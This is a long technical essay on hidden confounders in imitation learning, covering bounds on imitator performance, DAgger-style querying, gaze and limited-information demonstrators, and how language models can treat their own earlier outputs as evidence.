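Take drivers stuck behind a lorry who overtake 60% of the time, with a good outcome in 90% of those cases. They stay behind in the other 40%, and 85% of those cases go well. The drivers' overall success rate is 0.54 + 0.34 = 88%. What would happen to an imitator that always overtook? In the 60% of cases where drivers did overtake, the record gives the answer. In the other 40%, perhaps every attempt would have succeeded, or perhaps the drivers stayed back because they had noticed something that would have made every attempt fail. The imitator's success rate therefore lies between

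0.6 · 0.9 = 54% and 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 = 94%.

More recordings would not narrow this range. Its width is the share of cases in which the drivers did something else.

*Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies such ranges to the reward for each action and the situation that follows it, in tasks with many steps. The results depend on what the hidden state affects besides the demonstrator's action.

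| The hidden state also affects | What the imitator can achieve |
|---|---|
| Neither the reward nor the next situation | Ordinary methods can match the demonstrator |
| Only the reward | A guaranteed match, if some policy does well enough under the worst possible reward |
| Only the next situation | A guaranteed match, if some policy does well enough under the worst possible dynamics |
| Both | No guarantee |

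The proof for the last row uses the lower ends of the ranges. In one world that fits the data, an action succeeds only when the drivers would have chosen it. Always overtaking then succeeds 54% of the time, always staying behind succeeds 34%, and any mixture of the two falls in between. The drivers still succeed 88% of the time. Ruan and colleagues prove that such a world exists for any task of this type, as long as every combination of situation, action and reward has some chance of occurring in the data. In the 1,000 small tasks they generated at random, imitators consistently did worse than the demonstrator.

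If the hidden state affects only the reward, the imitator can still predict where its actions lead. It can make up for poorer choices by steering towards situations where the demonstrators did well and nearly always acted the same way, since the ranges there are narrow. The method looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall relative to the demonstrator. If that shortfall is zero or less, the policy is certain to do at least as well.

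This condition is hard to meet because imitation data usually lack rewards, so the method considers a whole family of possible ones. If that family includes the possibility that the demonstrator earned the full reward at every step, the shortfall can reach zero only when the imitator stays in situations where demonstrators never varied their behaviour. The guarantee is useful only if other knowledge rules out most possible rewards.

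In a driving simulation where the road might be slippery, this method earned more reward than plain cloning and a standard adversarial method, which trains the imitator until a second network cannot tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's. Slipperiness in the simulation affects the reward but not the car's next position. On a real road it would affect both, so the last row of the table would apply.

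If the hidden state affects only what happens next, the imitator trains against the worst dynamics that fit the data. Ruan and colleagues tested this method on a task built from intensive care records, where hidden factors included the carers' experience, and it again beat both alternatives.

Assuming a limit on how strongly the hidden state influences choices can make the ranges much narrower. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets such a limit and chooses the policy with the best worst case. In the usual version of its model, the limit applies to the odds of each choice. If hidden factors could at most double or halve a driver's odds of overtaking, the range for always overtaking would shrink from 54–94% to 86–92%. This calculation needs recorded outcomes, and whether the limit should be a factor of two or ten cannot be determined from the recordings.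 An analyst can still calculate how large the limit would have to be before a policy stopped looking safe.

### Do people fit these assumptions?

In the experiments by Swamy, Shao and Zeng and their colleagues, the demonstrators were programs and the researchers added the noise themselves, so they could make sure that it was additive and ended within the time the methods allow. The effects of human moods and beliefs may not be additive or end within that time.

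Suppose a driver's impatience has a correlation of 0.9 between one step and the next. After 10 steps the correlation is still 0.35, and after 20 steps it is 0.12. It never reaches zero, so no k is strictly correct, and increasing k weakens the instrument. In the choice experiments described earlier, mice followed the same strategy for tens or hundreds of trials.

People also respond directly to the past. *Investigating the effect of response autocorrelation on n-back analyses of serial dependence* (2026) describes a well-established bias in which a stimulus seems more like the previous one than it really is. The previous situation then affects the action other than through the present situation, so it is not a valid instrument for Swamy and colleagues' method. Shao and colleagues' framework can accommodate this by treating the memory as part of what the demonstrator knows.

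Such memories can be hard to tell from noise that changes slowly. Simulations in *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* show that random drift in the threshold for choosing one answer over another can make people's past choices seem to influence their later ones when they do not.

In the framework by Shao and colleagues, k is in effect a cut-off. The method removes influences shorter than k as noise. An influence that outlasts k stays in the policy, and the imitator infers it from the history and copies it. Copying it is a mistake if the influence is wind, but may be what one wants if it is a mood.

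The additive assumption is harder to defend. A tired driver reacts late to everything instead of pressing the brake a fixed amount harder. Someone who misreads a sign takes a different road. If a driver either brakes fully or misses the hazard, the average is gentle braking, which the driver never does. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that without additive noise the effect generally cannot be identified, only bounded, and they do not recommend their method for most healthcare data.

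Removing noise can also change what the imitator is copying. Swamy and colleagues assume that the same kind of disturbance will act on the imitator. If the stabiliser is still there, an imitator that gives 2s units of throttle reproduces the recorded flights, because the wind and the stabiliser supply the rest. But suppose u was instead a lapse of the pilot's attention, which let the drone fall back and then made the pilot overcorrect. The equations are the same, but nothing will supply the lapses when the imitator flies, so its throttle has a variance of 4, while the recorded throttle has a variance of 13. The lower variance is useful if the goal is a steady drone, but it is an error if the goal is to learn how a human would fly it.

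One could estimate the lapses from the difference between the recorded actions and the corrected policy, then add them back to the policy at the right rate. This works if the recording includes everything the demonstrator knew. Otherwise, the difference also includes decisions the demonstrator made for good but unrecorded reasons, and adding them back at random would turn them into mistakes.

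## Which changes to data collection reduce the problem?

Someone who can still decide how to collect the data can let the imitator act during training, record more of what the demonstrator knew, or give the demonstrator less information. They then don't have to rely on assumptions about noise.

### Asking about the imitator's own runs

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching. At each step of a training run:

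1. The imitator predicts which action the demonstrator would take, given the history so far.
2. It draws an action from that prediction, and the environment responds to it.
3. The demonstrator, who knows the hidden state, reveals what they would have done. The less likely the imitator thought this answer was, the larger its penalty.
4. The answer never enters the history, and the run continues from the imitator's own action.

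Because of the last step, the imitator chose every past action in the history without knowing the hidden state. Averaging the demonstrator's answers over all runs with the same history therefore gives the interventional policy. In the bandit example, an imitator trained this way becomes less likely to pull an arm again after that arm fails, whereas a clone becomes more likely to.

The procedure resembles DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), a standard method that runs the imitator, asks the demonstrator what to do in the situations it reached, and retrains the imitator on all the data so far. DAgger is meant to stop mistakes from leading the imitator into unfamiliar situations, so it helps less as the imitator gets better at predicting the demonstrator. Ortega and colleagues explain that when there is a hidden state, questioning the demonstrator remains necessary however good the model is and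 however much data it has, because training on the recordings alone produces the wrong policy.

### A guarantee for long runs

Swamy and colleagues, in their work on hidden contexts, prove what such training can achieve over a long run. They study the average imitation gap, which is the demonstrator's total reward minus the imitator's, divided by the number of steps T. As T grows without limit, the average gap is at most

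H · ε for an imitator that learns from answers about its own runs, and

Σ_t ε_t for a clone.

Here ε is the error that remains late in the imitator's own runs, and H limits how much performance the demonstrator loses when recovering from a single mistake. The clone's bound sums its errors on the demonstrations over every step, so early errors count in full. If ε is zero and H is finite, the imitator eventually does as well as the demonstrator on average.

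The guarantee requires that the hidden state stay the same throughout a run and that the history eventually reveal enough about it to judge actions as if it were known. The imitator's model must also be able to represent a policy whose errors die out. Finally, mistakes must be repairable, because otherwise H grows with the length of the run.

A clone can do badly even if its error rate falls toward zero over time. Swamy and colleagues show this with a walker on a cliff that steps off at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). By step 99, the chance of a new mistake is only 1%, but so is the chance that the walker is still on the cliff. The guarantee for on-policy learning would not help here, because no demonstrator could climb back up.

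A long-run average is also a poor measure of how the imitator performs before it has worked out the hidden state. If a car skids on the first icy bend, its journey may end before its average can improve.

Swamy and colleagues tested the theory on the two running robots whose clones did worse with a longer history. For HalfCheetah, the imitator never received the target speed, only a signal of whether it was running above or below that speed. For Ant, the target speed was hidden for the first 200 steps and then appeared in the input.

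With DAgger, the longer history caused no sharp decline, and imitators with history eventually predicted the demonstrator's actions better than those without it. When Ant's target speed appeared, every method's error fell, but DAgger's fell the most.

Both methods used similar amounts of computation in this comparison, but DAgger had more data. Each started with 25 demonstrations, and DAgger then received the demonstrator's answers on another 180 runs for HalfCheetah and 225 for Ant. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the extra data. But Vuorio and colleagues also found that DAgger did much better than cloning when both had unlimited demonstrations. In all three of their control tasks, DAgger quickly approached the performance of an imitator that received the hidden state.

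### Exploring instead of asking

Vuorio and colleagues replace the questions with practice in the environment. As the imitator acts, one network learns to infer the hidden state by predicting what happens next. The imitator doesn't know the hidden state when it acts, so the network can learn about that state only from the effects of the actions. This network then estimates the hidden state in each recorded demonstration, and a second network learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation and that estimate. When the imitator later acts on its own, it keeps updating its estimate and uses the second network to choose its actions.

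In the bandit, this method closely matched the interventional policy but needed more rounds of training than cloning. In the three control tasks, it beat cloning, matched DAgger in two and came close in the third. The researchers note that DAgger had a particular advantage with the four-legged robot, which could set off in the wrong direction before it had enough observations to infer the goal. The demonstrator's answers showed the robot how to recover.

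They also tried generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which is similar to the adversarial method described earlier. GAIL beat cloning only on the spacecraft task and did worse on the other two, even with four times as much data per training step. In theory, methods of this kind can also solve the problem without asking the demonstrator anything.

Exploration requires an environment where mistakes do little harm. A simulator is the obvious choice, but it has to include the hidden state and make it occur as often as it does in life. Someone who doesn't know that drivers listen to ice forecasts may not think to simulate invisible ice. The method also doesn't work for private states such as whims, because they have no effect on the world that the first network could detect.

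### What a person can no longer tell the imitator

The demonstrators in these experiments were programs that could read the hidden state at any moment. A person who watches a video of the imitator's run and explains what they would do doesn't have that access.

A person asked what they would do partway through the imitator's drive has not heard the horn, although someone could tell them about it. They also don't remember the cyclist they would have overtaken two streets earlier, although watching the drive from the beginning might help. If the imitator has turned into a street that no driver with a destination would have entered, there is no original plan to ask about, so the person has to invent one, and may invent a different one at the next question.

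This can produce behaviour that no human ever showed. In the earlier example, people arbitrarily decide to press a button either three or five times. The imitator asks a person what to do after each press, and each time the person imagines a new plan. After three presses, half the answers are to stop. After four, anyone who imagines a plan of three presses says to stop, because there have already been too many. An imitator that learns these answers perfectly stops after four presses in a quarter of its runs, which no demonstrator ever did. More questions would only make it more certain of this pattern.

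The answers may still be useful if the goal is good performance. A person who doesn't know whether the road is icy may advise driving slowly, which is sensible for an imitator that doesn't know either. But that advice doesn't show how people who have seen a forecast drive. Letting the person take the controls for a while would make their later answers more consistent, since they would then be following their own plan.

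Another limitation is that a demonstrator who knows the hidden state never shows how to find it out. In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) trained programs on a grid with a target in one of its four corners. The demonstrating program knew which corner and always went straight there. The imitator did not know, but it had enough time to visit all four. A program that had the same information as the imitator but learned by trial and error succeeded every time, while an imitator trained with DAgger succeeded in 38% of runs. In another grid, where the imitator had to turn around to see obstacles but the demonstrator did not, DAgger succeeded in 15% of runs.

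The imitators in these grids received no history beyond their previous action, which probably explains part of the failure. But a longer memory would not solve the puzzle with the gold and the tiger, because the informed demonstrator would never answer "listen first".

### Recording the missing facts

The most direct remedy is to give the imitator the missing information, for example by adding a microphone to a car. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends extra sensors when the observation history cannot reveal a fact that the demonstrator relied on. If such sensors are unavailable, the imitator must learn a response that works reasonably well whatever the fact is.

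Recording a hidden state can help even if the imitator will never observe it. Vuorio and colleagues point out that the interventional policy can be calculated from demonstrations that include the hidden state. If a researcher notes which forecast each driver heard, the recordings show how common each forecast is, how people drive after hearing it, and how the car responds on the roads that forecast describes. These are all the terms in the interventional formula, so the imitator can learn to infer ice from how its tyres grip, without treating its own speed as evidence.

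As with very long recordings, this works only if the data contain the relevant combinations, such as people who heard an ice forecast and drove fast anyway.

### Where people look

Eye tracking helps mainly with causal confusion. *GABRIL* recorded people's gaze during 1,160 minutes of play across 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. It turned the gaze points into a map of the important parts of each image, with fainter marks for where the person looked shortly before and after, since people often look at things just before they matter.

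Training adds a penalty to the usual cloning objective:

total loss = cloning loss + λ · (difference between the gaze map and the network's activity map).

The activity map shows which parts of the image produce the strongest responses in the network, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The imitator doesn't need gaze data when it acts.

On the ordinary games, the method scored 13.0% higher than cloning on average. When the researchers added a misleading marker that showed the previous action, the gain was 27.1%. The paper's headline figure of 179% compares the method's improvement over cloning with those of other methods, not its score with cloning's. In driving, the method beat cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on unfamiliar ones.

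Gaze training often recovered only part of the score lost to the misleading marker. In the game Demon Attack, the marker reduced the clone's average score from 734 to 263, and gaze training raised it to 437. In Seaquest, the marker reduced the score from 506 to 406, and gaze training raised it to 568, higher than without the marker. Adding a technique that uses gaze to decide which parts of the network to switch off during training raised the average gain in the games with the marker to 32.7%.

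A gaze map can't show a pedestrian outside the camera's view or reproduce a sound. People also look at things that don't affect their decisions. For example, a flashing dashboard light might attract a driver's gaze as well as the network's attention. The researchers note that their method doesn't address the copying of past actions over time.

### What people are about to do

A person's intended action can be evidence about unmeasured causes. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) gives the example of a casino with two slot machines. Whether a player is drunk and whether a machine is blinking together determine which machine the player wants. The casino exploits this by making that machine pay out less often.

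Players who follow their inclination win 15% of the time, and players whom an inspector sends to a random machine win 30%. Both figures are the same for each machine, so neither machine looks better and standard learning algorithms do no better than guessing. But a random choice agrees with the player's inclination half the time, so if x is the success rate for going against it,

30% = ½ · 15% + ½ · x, which gives x = 45%.

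Players can therefore do better by noticing which machine they are about to choose and using the other one. This triples their success rate, because the intended choice contains information about drunkenness and blinking, which nobody measures. The simple subtraction no longer works with more than two machines. The proposal for that case is to interrupt people just before they act, record the machine they intended to choose, and then assign them one at random.

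*Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) applies the idea to a simulated physician who treats the same patient repeatedly. The patient's mood and wealth affect both the physician's decisions and the patient's health, but a program that could take over the treatment receives neither. Even with a complete model of how treatment works, the program alone did no better than random treatment. When it also received the physician's intended treatment before each decision, it did better than every other policy in the test. The physician's own decisions were worse than random, but the intended treatments were still useful to the program as evidence of the patient's mood and wealth.

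Zhang and Bareinboim prove that access to the human's intention never reduces the best performance a program can achieve. They also prove that the program doesn't need this access if no hidden state influences the human's decision. Their program is designed to maximise reward rather than to imitate, and it needs a human present whenever it acts, because that human supplies the intention.

In an ordinary recording, people usually do what they intend, so writing down the intention at the same moment adds nothing to the recorded action. Recording the intention does help when something disturbs the action. In the earlier example of a drone in a headwind, a log of the pilot's throttle input would have separated it from the stabiliser's without an instrument. Recording a plan before the person carries it out can also help, because a plan such as "I am going to turn left at the lights" describes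 a state that the next several actions depend on.

### How far to trust people's reasons

People can also explain their actions while they work or afterwards, but a sincere explanation may still be wrong. Suppose a driver brakes 20 times, 12 times because of a horn and 8 times out of habit, but afterwards attributes all 20 to a horn. Horns would then appear to have caused all of the braking, when they actually caused 60% of it.

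An explanation that someone makes up after acting predicts the action very well because the action helped to produce it, just as a dashboard brake light predicts braking because braking turns it on. Asking people for their reasons before they act reduces the risk of such explanations, although the question may change what they do. A stronger test is to vary the supposed cause. For example, researchers can play a horn on randomly chosen trials and check whether both the driving and the explanations change when it sounds. This test is harder to apply to memories and intentions, which researchers can't switch on and off so easily.

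Even accurate reasons don't give an imitator the facts behind them. If an imitator learns perfectly from the recordings both to write down a reason and to act on it, it takes each next action with the same probability as an ordinary clone, whose policy already averages over the hidden reasons. Writing "I heard a horn" is the imitator's own action, so it's no better evidence of a horn than pressing the brake. The same is true if another model guesses the reasons for the recorded actions, and its guesses may also be wrong.

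Written reasons are more useful for private states. An imitator that writes "I will pass on the left" and keeps the note in its history can stick to the plan. For world-linked states, engineers can use the reasons to choose which sensor to add, or the imitator can use them to decide what to check before it acts. If the reasons are informative but unreliable, an analyst can treat them as noisy measurements of the hidden state, like the blood test in the method by Bo and Ghassami. That method requires a second clue to the same state.

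### Giving the demonstrator less information

If the demonstrator has only the information that the imitator will have, their actions can't depend on anything the imitator can't perceive. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach in CARLA, a driving simulator. The usual demonstrator there is a program with access to the exact position and speed of every vehicle, including those that the imitator's cameras can't see.

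The researchers changed the program so that it ignored pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights outside the camera's view, and took darkness and bad weather into account when deciding what was visible. They also made it drive more cautiously where the imitator would be uncertain, by slowing down at night and in heavy rain, braking near visible hazards, and leaving more room for oncoming traffic when turning.

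The researchers then trained the same network separately on equal amounts of driving by the old and new demonstrators. The driving score, out of 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and other violations. With the new demonstrator, the imitator's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2, whose routes are about 2 kilometres long, and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive, whose routes are about 150 metres long. The new demonstrator drove about as well as the old one, so the improvement did not come from copying a better driver. Some of it may have come from more cautious demonstrations, though, because the researchers changed the demonstrator's driving rules as well as the information it received.

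They also reduced the gap in intentions. The demonstrator followed a detailed route, but the imitator received only a single point to aim for and sometimes steered into obstacles to reach it. The table shows the effect of each change in turn.

| Change | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrator | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Demonstrator with limited information and more caution | 34.1 | 84.9 |
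| Network no longer adds the target point at a late stage | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Imitator receives three route points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |

With more data and sensors, the best version scored 62 and 95.2, compared with the demonstrator's 73 and 96.8. The gap remained very large in an unfamiliar town with much longer routes, where the imitator scored 4.0 and the original demonstrator 58.5 on a version of the score adjusted for distance. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap in the familiar towns to the usual weaknesses of cloning, such as compounding errors.

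*RAIL* trains the demonstrator to work within the imitator's limits. Two networks learn to turn the demonstrator's and the imitator's observations into matching summaries, which should contain only what both can observe. The demonstrator then learns the task by trial and error from its summary alone. The imitator succeeded in every run on the two grids where DAgger had succeeded in 38% and 15% of runs. Because the demonstrator could no longer go straight to the target, it had to learn to search, which the imitator could copy.

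Mammadov and colleagues checked whether the summaries still contained the secret. A network that predicted the target corner from the demonstrator's first summary was right 25.4% of the time, about as often as a random guess. In another version, the researchers let the demonstrator's reward influence what went into the summaries. The demonstrator still succeeded every time on the grid with four corners, but the imitator's success fell to 28% because private information had got back into the summaries.

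Some kinds of information are probably more important to remove than others. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of methods in which a model learns from a better-informed version of itself, concludes that information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution. In a search task, the target's location would be an extreme case. *Racing the Clock* (2026) compares two planners for robots that look for objects indoors, one that knows the whole scene and one that has to search room by room.

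These demonstrators were all programs, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work with people. One could ask a person to drive using only the imitator's camera images, with no sound. They might slow down at blind corners and rely on the same visible cues as the imitator. In the puzzle with the gold and the tiger, someone who didn't know where the gold was would have a reason to listen first, so the imitator would see an example of listening, which informed demonstrators never provide.

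The effects of memory and intention are harder to remove. Researchers could give the driver a randomly chosen destination for each trip and record it, so that the data would include where the driver intended to go. They could also use unfamiliar roads, so that local knowledge would matter less. But the recordings would show how people drive with restricted senses and assigned goals, which may differ from how they normally drive.

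| Change | What it fixes | What it needs | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about the imitator's own runs | Self-delusion and unfamiliar situations | A demonstrator who still has the hidden state when asked | How to find out what the demonstrator already knew |
| Exploring the environment | Self-delusion | Safe practice with realistic hidden states | Private states and situations the demonstrations don't cover |
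| Recording gaze | Some causal confusion | Eye tracking during demonstrations | Causes outside the image and copying of past actions |
| Recording intentions and reasons | Some missing information about hidden causes | Accurate reports, preferably from before the action | Facts the imitator can't check for itself |
| Limiting the demonstrator's information | Differences in perception | New demonstrations under the same limits as the imitator | Unrecorded memories and intentions, and how people act with full information |

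## Do language models trained on human text have this problem?

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. The people who wrote the text are the demonstrators, each token is an action, and the training is behavioural cloning. Text leaves out much of what its writers knew, intended and looked up. An encyclopedia entry gives a date but not the archive where its author found it, and someone may write "as discussed" in an email without describing the discussion. Writers also delete most of their mistakes before the text is finished.

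Some of what one document omits appears in others. If a thousand documents state a fact, a model can learn it without inferring it from one writer's choice of words. Facts are more likely to stay hidden from the model when they are rarely written down, private, or newer than the training data. The current user's intentions are also hidden until the user explains them.

As with other recordings, the missing information can be private or world-linked. A novelist's decision that the butler is the murderer is private, so a model that happens to have written clues against the butler should make him guilty. Who wrote a scientific paper is world-linked and doesn't depend on what the model has written, so an earlier guess at a name is no reason to repeat it.

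### How a guess becomes evidence

Ortega and colleagues work through a conversation of four words. A user supplies x₁, the model generates x₂, the user supplies x₃, and the model predicts x₄. Let θ stand for everything that the writers of the training text knew or intended but did not write down. The model's prediction is an average over the possible values of θ, with weights

P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₂ | θ, x₁) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂).

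The factor P(x₂ | θ, x₁) belongs there only if an informed person wrote x₂. The model wrote it, so the interventional weights leave the factor out:

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂).

They illustrate the error with an imagined fast-food assistant that says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that it has tacos, and then goes back to saying it has cheeseburgers.

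*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues) gives the example of a model that guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a research paper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the author is equally likely to be Maxwell or Kelvin, and that people who name an author in print are right 95% of the time. The model picks Maxwell at random. The user replies that it was Kelvin, and users are right 80% of the time. The probability of Maxwell should now be 20%. But if the model treats its own guess as an informed writer's statement, it will put the odds on Maxwell at 19 to 4, a probability of 83%. As with the slot machine, the error persists because the demonstrators' choices are stronger evidence than the feedback.

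To avoid this, a model would have to treat its own tokens as interventions and the user's as observations. Ortega and colleagues point out that either party could produce any given token, so the model would have to learn each token in both roles. Three tokens with two possible values each would give 64 possible histories instead of 8. Chat systems mark whose turn it is, but this helps only if the model learned from turns it had written itself. If knowledgeable people wrote the example replies, the marker for the model's turn in effect labels the text as written by an expert.

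As in other tasks, the error is small when observations reveal θ, for example if the user has pasted in the paper's title page.

### What changes when a model trains on its own results

Douglas and colleagues measured self-delusion in a small network that learned to open a padlock with 15 switches. The demonstrators knew the code, but the recordings did not contain it. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five varied. Because the demonstrators never flipped a wrong switch, the network learned to predict that the lock would open after moves like theirs. It made the same prediction after its own moves, even though it was guessing the five settings that varied.

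The researchers compared the network's predicted probability that the lock would open with the true probability, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions agree. The result was 1.3863, the same as for a network that is certain the lock will open when the true chance is one in four. They then let the network play, recorded whether the lock opened, and trained it further on those games. This removed most of the false certainty, reducing the divergence to 0.1773. The success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the extra training could not supply the missing code.

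This works because the network's own moves, unlike the demonstrators', are not evidence of what the code is. But the games must include real outcomes. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text is simply added to the web pages it later trains on, retraining will reinforce its errors.

### Moves that suit a weaker player

Douglas and colleagues identify a separate failure, predictor-policy incoherence, which can occur even when no fact about the world is hidden. For example, developers can train a model on games labelled with their results, then have it generate a game labelled as a win. The model tends to play the opening moves of past winners, but those moves suited the players in the data, who may have been worse than the model at playing the rest of the game.

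In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any other sequence that starts with a diamond loses, and any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time. Players who choose at random therefore win a quarter of the games they start with a diamond and half of those they start with a heart. Two thirds of the winners started with a heart, so a model that imitates winners also starts with a heart two thirds of the time. But this model would always win if it started with a diamond, because every winner who started that way played two more. Similarly, a language model might avoid a proof strategy that most people fail with, even if it could complete the proof.

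The formal version covers tasks with a fixed starting point, finite numbers of situations, actions and steps, and either success or failure at the end. For a policy π, define

G(π)(a | s) = P_π(a | s, success),

which is how often π takes action a in situation s during successful runs. The incoherence of π is the KL divergence of G(π) from π, added up over all situations. Douglas and colleagues prove that replacing π with G(π) again and again leads to an optimal policy, provided the first policy gives every action some chance in every situation. In the card game, the model's chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, and its success rate rises from 2/3 to 3/4, 5/6 and 9/10.

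They tested this with a network that learned tic-tac-toe from all 255,168 possible games, then trained further on games it had played against random moves. A win counted as 1 and a draw as ½. When the network moved first and generated games labelled as wins, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then to 0.83. Its incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 but then rose to 4.63. This rise doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a decline only in the limit. The experiment also doesn't show that greater coherence caused the better scores. The researchers did not test either failure in a full-scale language model.

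### Copying people who know more

A model can make a false statement even when it has no earlier guess to misread. In *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021), Leo Gao points out that people don't need to ask about what they already know. A model that copies them will ask as rarely as they did, even if it knows less. It will in effect pick the missing fact at random from the plausible options, then act as confidently as if it had observed it. The output won't show that the model guessed. If the model instead knows more than the people it copies, it may ask questions whose answers it doesn't need.

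In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) first measured how well the language model Llama 2 7B could already answer each question. They then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a smaller set of examples, using a multiple-choice test in which the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's answers moved towards an even split between B and C. When the training answers used all four letters equally, so did the model's guesses.

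In a trivia test, they labelled the training questions that were unfamiliar to the model "I don't know", and the model learned to give that answer to new unfamiliar questions. When they put the same number of these labels on randomly chosen questions, the model did not learn when to use the phrase. This supports Gao's argument, because the model learned from the unfamiliar examples what to do when it had no answer. If those examples contain confident answers from people who know more than the model, it learns to invent answers.

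Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, provide less direct evidence. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on factual questions and varied the share of "unknown" ones, which the original model had never answered correctly in repeated attempts. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and they did almost no harm if training stopped when performance on separate questions peaked. With longer training, accuracy on new questions, in per cent, roughly followed

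accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U,

where K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model had learned, as shares of the whole training set.

After 50 passes through a training set containing only unknown facts, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions that the original model had reliably got right. So learning new facts damaged its recall of old ones. But the test always required an answer, so it could not show whether the model had become more willing to guess. Another possible explanation is that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts, and *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that they do.

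### Do models correct their own mistakes?

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply and compared how often the model still reached the right answer. The blind spot is

1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

The blind spot averaged 64.5% in 14 open models without special reasoning training. If a model with a blind spot of that size recovered from 60% of the user's errors, it would recover from only 21% of its own. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

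The models could work out the right answers, so this is not self-delusion in the strict sense. Some of the errors were as simple as saying that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training on example replies that contain almost no corrections. In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the median reply had no words such as "wait" or "however" that can signal a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, the medians were 30 and 170. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and fine-tuning one model on 5,306 of the reasoning examples reduced it by 76%.

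In two models, Tsui also found a pattern of internal activity that depended on whether the error was in the user's turn or the model's. Changing the pattern to the one for the user's turn made the models correct more of their own errors. The models therefore distinguish their own text from the user's, as the theory requires, but they correct errors more readily in the user's text than in their own.

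Tests with planted errors overstate how much a model could fix. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and attributed them to the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest.

Errors can also make further errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total by looking up a number at each turn and adding it. They replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then checked only whether the latest addition was correct, even if the previous total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more often the models got turn 100 wrong. Larger models were more accurate after a long history of correct answers, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

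All the numbers were in view, so the relevant hidden state is how careful the writer is. Suppose half of writers make errors in 1% of steps and the other half in 20%, for an average of 10.5%. After a single error, the writer is 95% likely to be one of the careless ones, and the predicted error rate for the next step rises to 19%. This prediction is correct for human text, and a perfect imitator would behave the same way because carelessness is also a private state here. Making more errors after the first is a fault only if the goal is a correct total.

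The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, may have made these models less inclined to continue the existing pattern. Their second explanation is that the models worked out each step without referring to their earlier answers. Removing the history helped ordinary models too, which supports the second explanation.

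### Misreadings that last through a conversation

Conversations in which the user's intention emerges gradually are closer to self-delusion. The model has to guess the intention at first, and its guess stays in the history. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes early misreadings that persist even after the user corrects them.

In one test, the user revealed each coding problem piece by piece. GPT-5-mini solved 15.8% of the problems when it saw the full conversation. It solved 64.4% when a separate analysis restated the task from the user's messages alone and, if it found something wrong, replaced the old conversation with a summary. The researchers had selected difficult problems, so the usual gain is probably smaller. In a test with more natural conversations, the newer GPT-5.4 solved 25 of 40 problems (62.5%) with the best version of the method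 and 22 (55%) with the full history.

Deleting all the model's replies stops it from treating its guesses as evidence, but can also remove information it needs. In a test where models used software tools, the replies contained the only record of what the tools had returned, and every model scored 0% without them. Even the interventional policy needs a record of its past actions, because it can't interpret an observation without knowing which action led to it.

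The analysis had the same problem. When it could use the model's replies to work out what the user wanted, accuracy on two of three tasks was lower than with no help. Instructions to ignore the replies did not eliminate the difference. At least part of the problem therefore seems to come from seeing a wrong interpretation, rather than from how a model treats words in its own turn.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested GPT-5.2 and three open reasoning models on real conversations and found related errors. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used one method of analysis and later asked for a different method. When the model's earlier reply was in its context, it carried over a setting that did not belong in the new code. Without that reply, it wrote the code correctly. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often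 produced answers that a GPT-5 judge rated equally good or better. Reasoning may therefore protect a model from old arithmetic errors but not from old misreadings.

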